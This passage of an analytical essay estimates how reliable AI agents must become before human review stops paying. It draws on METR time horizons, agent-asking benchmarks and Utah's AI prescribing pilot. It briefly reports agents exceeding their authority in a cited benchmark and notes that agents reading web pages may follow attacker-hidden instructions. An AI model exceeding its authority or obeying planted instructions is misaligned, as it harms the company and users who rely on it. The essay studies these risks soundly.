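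A payment run has a similar problem. Suppose an agent is paying 1,000 suppliers $500 each and halts after 600. The company pays $300,000 twice if someone restarts the run from the beginning, and 400 suppliers go unpaid if nobody restarts it. The 601st payment may be the hardest to sort out, because the agent may have sent it and then halted before recording the bank's reply.

Engineers worked out solutions to these problems long before AI agents existed. A database can treat a group of changes as a transaction, applying all of them or none, so an agent that halts partway leaves the data unchanged. For a large migration, engineers can copy the addresses, switch the software over, and remove the old ones only when everything works. The agent can then halt after any stage and the shop keeps running. In a payment run, each payment can carry a unique number, so that the bank ignores a second request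 with the same number. But none of these methods can recall an email or get money back from a fraudster. A company also has to build a safe stop into each kind of agent task, because agents have no equivalent of the hard shoulder that any car can use.

Interrupting an agent can be dangerous when the task has no safe stopping point. A safety driver can usually make a car safer by braking, but someone who stops an unprotected migration halfway may do more damage than the mistake they feared. A reviewer therefore has to check the plan and the backup before the agent takes its first irreversible step.

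Safe stops also change which failures count. Suppose an agent hands back 5% of its tasks unfinished and silently gets another 0.1% wrong. Most benchmarks would put its success rate at about 95%. If its stops are safe, the company can treat the 5% as work for someone else to finish and consider only the 0.1% when it decides whether to end review, but if they leave databases half changed, the 5% matters too.

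### Asking for help

An agent can stop safely only if it recognises that something is wrong or unclear. Agents tend to request help too rarely, whereas Waymo's cars tend to request it more often than they need to, since their software usually resolves the question before a remote assistant answers.

Pochampally tested how often ten models checked with the user before acting. In one test, each model read about a proposed action and chose to take it, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In another, it carried out 48 of the same scenarios with simulated tools and could ask the user a question at any time. Every model asked less often when doing the work than when judging a proposal. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgements but only 4.2% of the tasks it carried out.

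An agent that asks fewer questions isn't necessarily worse. Three people labelled all 156 scenarios and all agreed on only 79, so when to ask is often a matter of opinion. The test with tools also differed in several ways, such as never mentioning permission, and Pochampally couldn't determine which difference caused the drop. Still, the result means that a company can't describe situations to an agent and learn from its answers how often it will ask.

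*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice missing information and ask for it. In each of its 300 programming and database tasks, about four necessary facts are missing or unclear, and agents can ask for them. Four leading models of the time completed 75–89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when given all the facts, but only 4–24% when they had to notice the gaps themselves. In the programming tasks, no model asked about more than 36.2% of the gaps, and only between a quarter and just over half of the questions were relevant, depending on the model.

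The benchmark is harsh because missing a single gap fails the whole task. An agent that noticed each gap 60% of the time would find all four in only 13% of tasks (0.6⁴). Most everyday requests probably have fewer gaps, and newer models may do better. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and it improved even on the type of task left out of its training.

Clear instructions help as well. When Pochampally gave three models a written rule for when to ask, they made the right choice at least 97% of the time. A company can therefore get some of the benefit by writing down which actions need approval, without waiting for better models.

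Even a well-chosen question takes up someone's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes two coding agents that need the same person at once. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and the other needs to know whether a customer can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. An agent that asks early can work on something else while it waits, much as a Waymo keeps driving while it waits for an answer. But if the agent could have found the answer itself, it has delayed the other agent unnecessarily.

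### Copies, adversaries and liability

Identical software can repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices, as when three Waymos drove into the same construction closure. Suppose a shop's refund agent misapplies the returns policy and wrongly pays $40 on 1 request in 100. A clerk who made the same mistake and handled 100 requests a day would cost the shop $40 a day. Copies of the agent that together handled 10,000 requests a day would cost it $4,000 a day. Some failures stay isolated, such as one caused by a single damaged order record. The shop can cap the total it refunds automatically each day, which limits the loss even if every copy makes the same mistake.

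Other drivers mostly want to avoid a collision, although a few people put traffic cones on Waymo cars to disable them. An agent that issues refunds attracts people who profit when it fails. A loophole that honest customers would hit once in 100,000 requests could become common within a day if a fraudster found it and told others, so a clean record with honest customers is poor evidence of the future failure rate. An agent that drafts code from a company's own files has fewer adversaries, but one that also reads web pages may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in them.

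Agents can exceed their authority even when no one is attacking them. Pochampally cites a benchmark, based on 44 real cases, in which agents did so in 10.5–26.6% of runs, more often under ordinary pressure than because of hidden instructions.

After a crash, an injured person can usually identify the car and the company that runs it. Someone whose data an agent has leaked may never learn the source of the leak, so the company responsible may not have to pay. Utah has tried to prevent this in medicine by making liability a condition of its AI trials. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatments, from using its terms of service to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm.

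Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in an earlier Utah pilot, has acknowledged that it and its physicians are liable for problems the AI creates, according to Drug Topics (2026). In the later phases, the AI will decide alone, but the prescription will still carry a physician's name. That gives the physician a reason to keep checking even if the state no longer requires it. No one knows how courts will divide the blame, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet", Michelle Mello said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*.

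### Four tasks compared with driving

| Feature | Driving | Drafting code behind tests | Changing a live system | Handling refunds | Prescribing medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one failure | Up to several deaths | Hours of extra work | From a brief outage to a huge data leak | Usually the price of one order | From a rash to a death |
| Can people undo it? | No | Yes | Only with a backup or a way back | Partly, since money is hard to recover | Only if they notice before it does harm |
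| Can someone check it first? | No | Yes | Yes, on a copy | Yes, if the shop delays payment | Yes |
| Is there a safe stop? | Usually | Yes | Only if engineers have built one | Yes, before payment | For acne, but not always for essential drugs |
| Does it ask when it should? | Often, and sometimes too readily | Often not, but tests catch some errors | Often not | Probably, if the rules are clear | Probably, if the limits are clear |
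| Do copies fail together? | Yes | Yes, but before release | Yes, perhaps for every customer | Yes, but a daily cap limits the loss | Yes, for similar patients |
| Is there an adversary? | Rarely | Rarely | Often | Often | Sometimes, for drugs that people misuse |
| Who is liable? | Mostly the operator | Mostly the company that releases the code | The operator, though customers may bear much of the harm | The shop | In Utah's pilots, the provider |

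Drafting code is the agent task least like driving. Changing a live system can be riskier than driving in several ways, because a mistake may stay hidden and reach every customer at once, and there may be no safe way to stop.

There is a little direct evidence on refunds. Pochampally adapted 17 decisions from a simulated retail help desk with written rules, and all three models tested got every one right. That is encouraging, but 17 decisions are too few to rule out a failure rate of about one in six.

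### Utah's acne pilot

A regulator has come closest to copying the staged removal of safety drivers in prescribing. Nolla's app analyses photographs of the patient's face and selects only topical treatments that the company has approved in advance. Sunil reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (2026) that the app covers mild to moderate acne and refers severe or complex cases to a human doctor. These limits are like a self-driving car's operating domain, and referring a patient to a doctor is like the car making a safe stop.

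Review then loosens in three stages, which Bruce (2026) covers in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*:

1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it is final.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The second-stage reviews are daily, and the pilot ends on 5 October 2027, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

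A hundred patients is a small sample for deciding to end prior approval. If none of them received a harmful prescription, the true rate of such prescriptions could still be as high as about 3% by the 3/*n* rule. After 500 patients with no harmful prescriptions, the limit would be 0.6%. If the AI's choices caused a severe reaction in one patient in 10,000, the chance of seeing a case among the first 500 would be about 5%.

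Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. At that rate, the physician might disagree with up to four of the first 100. Some disagreements will be about which of two suitable creams is better, so the figure doesn't measure how often the AI would harm someone.

The schedule is defensible mainly because acne creams rarely do serious harm. If a physician finds a bad choice the next day, the patient can stop using the cream, and patients the app refers elsewhere can usually wait. The same schedule would be reckless for a drug that can kill with one dose. Refusing to prescribe can also be unsafe, because a patient who runs out of a medicine they depend on may become ill.

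Mello warned of such "scope creep", in which approval of one use of AI quickly leads to much wider use. Stanford Law School notes that Utah has already allowed another company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric medications. Good results with creams would be weak evidence about those drugs, just as Waymo's record on city streets was weak evidence about freeways. It is also unclear whether Utah can authorise all of this alone. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the AI is a medical device that needs federal approval.

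### Required success rates

The success rates below are assumptions based on the break-even rule for review, with reviewers catching 60% of failures and a safe stop counting as a success. The harms and review costs are round numbers for illustration, and the last column is rounded up to the next whole number of nines.

| Task | Harm per failure | Cost of one review | Review stops paying when failures are rarer than | Required success rate |
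|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting code behind tests | $1,000 | $15 | 1 in 40 | 99% |
| Handling an ordinary refund | $100 | $1 | 1 in 60 | 99% |
| Prescribing an acne cream | $10,000 | $15 | 1 in 400 | 99.9% |
| Changing a live system, with a way back | $100,000 | $60 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% |
| Changing a live system, with no way back | $10 million | $60 | 1 in 100,000 | 99.999% |
| Prescribing a drug that can kill | $10 million | $15 | 1 in 400,000 | 99.9999% |

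The slow forecast assumes that agents need many more nines of reliability before people can stop checking them. That assumption fits irreversible changes to live systems and prescriptions for dangerous drugs. Karpathy's claim that production software needs reliability similar to driving is sound for those irreversible changes. The figure for dangerous drugs is deliberately strict, because it treats every wrong prescription as fatal. If only one in 100 killed the patient, the average harm would be about $100,000 and the required reliability would fall to 99.99%. A regulator might still insist on more, since break-even costs are a poor way to decide how much risk a patient should bear.

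Drafting code does not resemble driving, because good automatic tests can raise an agent's accuracy from 90% to above the required 99%. Ordinary refunds don't resemble it either, provided that the shop caps its losses and watches for fraud. Tasks involving acne creams or reversible changes to live systems fall in between, requiring 99.9% reliability.

Companies can also lower the required success rate by changing the task. If engineers divide an irreversible migration into stages that can each be undone, the agent needs a success rate of 99.9% instead of 99.999% before review can end.

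## How fast agents gain reliability and what that implies in years

Depending on the task, agents need between two and six nines of reliability before human review is no longer worthwhile. If agents improved at the pace of Waymo's disengagement record, each nine would take about 3.6 years. METR's time horizons are the best public evidence of how fast agents improve, and they can be converted into years per nine with a few assumptions.

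### METR's measurements

The 50% horizon of the best models has doubled faster in recent years. METR gave these estimates in January 2026:

| Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 197 days (6.5 months) |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| Since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) |

The choice of tasks affects these figures. On METR's older suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The estimate fell to 131 days after METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because weak older models did worse on the new suite and strong recent ones did better. The calculations below use a doubling time of 3.6 months, halfway between the two recent estimates.

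The starting point is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes. Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. She doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the test suite has few very long tasks and the model could already do most of its tasks.

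Stronger models are harder to measure accurately. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its task suite. Opus 4.6 is therefore a safer starting point than its successors.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, adds tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

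Models did worse where the work needed judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The doubling times above come from tasks that a computer can mark, so the estimates in years below apply to such tasks and are probably too short for work that depends on judgement.

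### From doubling times to nines

METR's curve relates an agent's chance of success to the length of the task:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *b* is the steepness of the curve. The gap between the two published horizons determines the steepness:

*b* = log 4 ÷ log (50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon)

Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is about 10.3 times its 80% horizon, so *b* is about 0.59. With that value, the curve gives a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds.

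The odds of failure are the chance of failure divided by the chance of success, which is (*t*/*h*)^*b* in METR's formula. Doubling the horizon divides the odds of failure on the same task by 2^*b*, which is about 1.5 for Opus 4.6. The odds of failure are 1 to 4 at 80% success and 1 to 99 at 99% success, about 25 times lower. At a factor of about 1.5 per doubling, that drop takes 7.8 doublings, or 28 months at 3.6 months each.

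Each further nine is a tenfold cut, which takes 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months. In general:

months per nine = 3.32 × doubling time in months ÷ *b*

The 3.32 is the number of doublings in a tenfold increase. The formula doesn't depend on how many nines the agent already has, so each additional nine takes the same time as long as the horizon doubles at a steady pace and the curve keeps its shape.

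The slow and fast forecasts are therefore more alike than they look. Karpathy said each nine takes as much work as the last, and METR's chart shows an exponential curve, but the two have the same form and similar rates. Twenty months per nine is about 1.7 years, and Karpathy's recollection of Tesla implies 1.7 to 2.5 years. Someone who expects review to end much sooner has to argue that the doubling time will shrink, that the curve will steepen, or that most work needs few nines.

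The doubling time makes a large difference:

| Doubling time | From 80% to 99% | Each further nine |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 months (since 2024) | 23 months | 16 months |
| 3.6 months (midpoint) | 28 months | 20 months |
| 4.3 months (since 2023) | 33 months | 24 months |
| 6.5 months (2019–2025) | 51 months | 36 months |

At the long-run average in the last row, a nine takes agents three years, not much less than Waymo's test cars.

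### The constant-failure-rate model

Ord's original model gives a more optimistic estimate. It assumes a constant failure rate, so the chance of success is 0.5^(*t*/*h*). For a reliable agent, doubling the horizon halves the chance of failure, so each additional nine takes 3.32 doublings, or 12 months. Going from 80% to 99% takes 4.5 doublings, or 16 months.

Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, does not fit Opus 4.6, however. For a 50% horizon of 12 hours, it predicts an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, but the measured one is 70 minutes. The agent fails far more often on fairly short tasks than the model predicts, so its last few failures should also take longer to remove.

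Another dataset fits Ord's model better. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates how long tasks take people from AI models' results instead of timing people. It puts the frontier models' 80% horizon at about 40 minutes and their 50% horizon at about two hours. That ratio of three is almost exactly what a constant failure rate predicts. But it finds that the 80% horizon doubles only about every seven months. With METR's type of curve, that ratio and doubling time give about 18 months per nine. This is close to the 20 months from METR's data because the steeper curve and the slower growth roughly cancel out.

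### How far the curve can be trusted

A task that takes a person 19 seconds is barely long enough to count as a task for an agent. The 19-second figure comes from extending a curve that METR fitted mostly to success rates well below 99%.

Small changes in the inputs shift the estimate a lot. In February, before correcting a mistake in its method in March, METR put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon at 63 minutes. The same calculation with those figures gives a 99% horizon of 9 seconds and 23 months per nine. The confidence interval for the 50% horizon matters more. If the 80% horizon stayed at 70 minutes, a nine would take 13 months with a 50% horizon of 5.3 hours and 35 months with one of 66 hours. That range exaggerates the uncertainty somewhat, because the two horizons tend to rise and fall together. Oddly, under this method a longer 50% horizon makes the forecast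 for high reliability worse unless the 80% horizon also lengthens enough to offset it.

It hasn't quite kept up. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of about 3.5 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 37 seconds, a ratio of less than six. Over the next 35 months, the curve flattened:

| Success rate | GPT-4 | Opus 4.6 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 minutes | 12 hours | 4.6 months |
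| 80% | 37 seconds | 70 minutes | 5.1 months |
| 99% (extrapolated) | 0.7 seconds | 19 seconds | 7.2 months |

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons. If the extrapolated 99% horizon instead kept doubling every 7.2 months, it would take about 56 months (4.7 years) to grow from 19 seconds to 70 minutes. Going from 80% to 99% success at the pace of Waymo's disengagements would take the same time. Two models are too few to establish that the curve is getting flatter, and the 0.7-second figure is obviously artificial, but a constant shape is a favourable assumption.

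If the curve keeps its shape, Opus 4.6's successors would need a 50% horizon of about 2,600 hours, more than a year of full-time work, to complete 70-minute tasks 99% of the time. To complete them 99.999% of the time, they would need a horizon of about 150,000 years of work. Companies will probably be able to trust an AI with an hour's programming before one can handle projects that long, either because the curve steepens or because agents become more reliable in ways the horizon doesn't capture, such as by checking their own work.

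### Faulty tasks and uncertain human times

METR's suite can't settle this question because it is too small to measure rare failures. An agent that succeeds in all six runs of a task could still fail that task more than a third of the time. Broken scoring on three of the 228 tasks would limit a perfect agent to 98.7%, so it would seem to fall short of 99%. When METR revised the suite, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks, generally because they had confusing instructions, were easy to cheat on or had scoring errors.

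The human times are uncertain too, especially for long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. The people it timed were also new to the material, so a "70-minute task" in METR's suite may take much less time for an employee who knows the code.

These errors affect the horizons more than the pace of improvement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) is a reanalysis that allows for uncertainty in the human times, and its doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. That is about 1.2 doublings, which would shift every date in this section by about four months. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people,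 a possible bias that remains untested.

The time a task takes a human may not measure how hard it is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models with a flexible curve. They found that tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also warn that the current pattern may not hold for tasks longer than today's.

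But their work partly supports the time-per-nine calculation. They also estimated each model's general ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. In their statistical model, a steady rise in ability cuts the odds of failure on any task at a steady rate. So the time per nine can stay constant even if minutes of human work are a poor measure.

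### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

The 20-month figure is an average over many tasks, and few companies have a mix of tasks that matches it. Suppose an agent fails only once in 10,000 attempts on 95% of the 70-minute jobs in a test suite, but always fails on the other 5%. Its overall success rate is about 95%, so the curve suggests that it needs years more work, but a company whose jobs are all of the first kind could stop reviewing them now.

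METR's data suggest that agents are uneven in this way. If luck alone decided each run, Nguyen and Fithian expected about 60% of the sets of repeated runs to be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. How much this matters depends on the question. Zhao cites an analysis by Jonas Moss in which the 80% horizon changes by about a factor of ten, depending on whether it describes a typical task of a given length or the average over all tasks of that length.

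Reliability on an individual task can therefore jump instead of rising smoothly. An agent may fail at a job with every model until a new release, then rarely fail at it again, much as coding agents suddenly improved for Karpathy in December 2025. A company can therefore learn far more by measuring agents' failures on its own work than by applying METR's average to it.

Task length still has a separate effect. In four experiments by Zhao, two open models made more mistakes on the same first steps when the task had twice as many steps in total. An agent that does a ten-minute job perfectly may therefore do it worse as part of a two-hour job, and dividing work into short, separate tasks may help more than the curve implies.

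### Success rates on real work

Benchmarks consist of clear tasks with automatic marking, and ordinary work is less tidy. OpenAI provided some of the first large-scale evidence about the difference on 18 November 2026, when OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how its own researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

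| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI's agents were much less reliable than METR's benchmark results would imply. They completed fewer than half of the 2–4 hour tasks in October, while Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February. But their reliability improved faster than on METR's curve. In seven months, the odds of failure fell by a factor of 2.9 on the shorter tasks and 3.6 on the longer ones. If that continued, each nine of reliability would take 15 months on the shorter tasks and 13 months on the longer ones, compared with 20 months on METR's curve.

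That comparison has weaknesses. Part of the gain may come from researchers learning which tasks to give an agent. Work completed without human help may also still be wrong. And agents that have just reached 46% are far from the success rates at which anyone would stop checking, so the steady pace may not last.

An agent's reliability depends as much on the type of work as on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models for users. The odds of failure were 11 times higher for writing the software, a gap of roughly one nine. At 20 months per nine, that work is almost two years behind monitoring inside the same company. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still says people are "central to AI development".

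In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses the company data to argue that the well-known charts are badly misleading. For the same models, the 80% horizons implied by benchmark scores are 33 times those inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. For the best models of September 2026, the benchmark trend gives 26.7 hours, while Naam's figures imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. He also finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

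Naam's 26.7 hours is extrapolated from general benchmark scores, not measured by METR, so part of the gap may come from converting those scores to hours. Some real requests may also be impossible or too vague to complete. These lower the 80% horizon no matter how skilled the agent is at the work. The agent has to notice the problem and ask about it, which agents often fail to do.

Even so, a gap of 33 times is hard to explain away completely. It equals about five doublings, so real-world horizons are about 18 months behind METR's if both grow at the same rate. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found a similar shortfall in a much smaller test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

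### Consistency and accuracy

A reviewer needs to know more than how often an agent succeeds. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering to measure four other qualities:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it copes with a reworded request, a changed data format or a tool that stops responding.
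- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often it breaks a rule, and how much harm follows.

The study tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two benchmarks. Accuracy rose substantially, but an overall score for the first three qualities improved only a little. That score excludes safety because an average would hide a rare disaster. Models from all the leading companies had similar scores.

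The finding suggests that a chart of rising accuracy makes agents look closer to working alone than they are. But the scores don't measure failure rates, so they can't be converted into years per added nine of reliability. One of the measures, consistency across repeated runs, also has to approach its maximum as accuracy nears 100%. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues take the agent's success rate *p* over repeated runs, calculate (2*p* − 1)², and average the results. An agent that always completes half its tasks and always fails the other half scores 1, while an equally accurate agent that completes every task half the time scores 0. Once an agent's average success rate reaches 99%, though, its score must be at least 0.96, so inconsistency on identical tasks is mainly a problem for agents that still fail often.

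METR's repeated runs suggest that requiring an agent to succeed every time shortens its task horizon moderately. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, who asked how long a task can be if the agent has to succeed four times out of four. That horizon was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one. If every failure happened at random at a constant rate, it would be four times shorter. A factor of 2.4 equals four or five months of progress.

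Poor robustness could last longer. Suppose an agent completes 99% of its tasks as worded in the benchmark, but fails one in 20 of those same tasks when someone words the request differently. Its success rate on the reworded requests is about 94%, and no amount of testing with the original wording would reveal this. A self-driving car can have the same weakness, as Waymo's freeway problems showed.

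### Years of review

The table below shows how many years after February 2026 agents would reach each success rate on a task that takes a person 70 minutes, starting from Opus 4.6's 80%. The last column shows how long the same task would take to reach each rate if agents gained reliability at the pace self-driving cars did.

| Required success rate | Constant failure rate (12 months per nine) | METR's curve (20 months per nine) | Waymo's disengagements (3.6 years per nine) |
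|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.3 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| 99.9% | 2.3 | 4.0 | 8.3 |
| 99.99% | 3.3 | 5.7 | 11.9 |
| 99.999% | 4.3 | 7.4 | 15.5 |
| 99.9999% | 5.3 | 9.0 | 19.1 |

The middle column is the best supported of the three. In it, agents reach 99% reliability, enough for code that has to pass good tests, in mid-2028, and 99.999%, which an irreversible change to a live system might require, in 2033. Only the last row comes close to Karpathy's decade. The first column is a reasonable optimistic case because its pace is close to the one in OpenAI's figures, although it rests on a curve that doesn't fit Opus 4.6.

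Several things could move a company's own date away from the middle column:

| Circumstance | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| The task takes a person ten times as long | 12 months later |
| The task takes a tenth as long | 12 months earlier |
| Real work is as much harder than benchmarks as Naam estimates | 18 months later |
| Automatic tests catch 95% of faulty work, and the agent tries again | 26 months earlier |
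| Nearly all failures are safe stops (5% of tasks, against 0.1% that go wrong silently) | 34 months earlier |
| The 99% horizon keeps doubling every 7.2 months | 99% takes 4.7 years instead of 2.3 |
| AI progress doubles in speed | All the times halve |

The first five effects can be roughly added together. A company with good tests, safe stops and work as tidy as a benchmark could already let an agent do some 70-minute tasks alone. A company with messy work and neither of those safeguards might wait four years for the same 99% reliability.

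Tests and safe stops matter more than most differences between the forecasts, and a company can build them without waiting for a better model. The company still has to prove reliability on its own work. Proving 99.999% reliability takes 300,000 tasks without a failure, so the company may not have the evidence until well after the agent is good enough.

The last row of the table may already be coming true. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined internal evidence about how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. If horizons now double twice as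 fast, each additional nine of reliability takes 10 months, and agents would reach 99.999% on 70-minute tasks in less than four years.

Lifland and colleagues responded by forecasting that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Outsiders can't check the evidence for the speed-up, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative. METR also says much of the evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

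Faster research might not shorten review equally for all kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can train models intensively. Automatic checks can also replace a reviewer most easily in those fields. Work that only a person can judge may get neither the faster progress nor the automatic checks, so its review could last much longer than an average across all work suggests.
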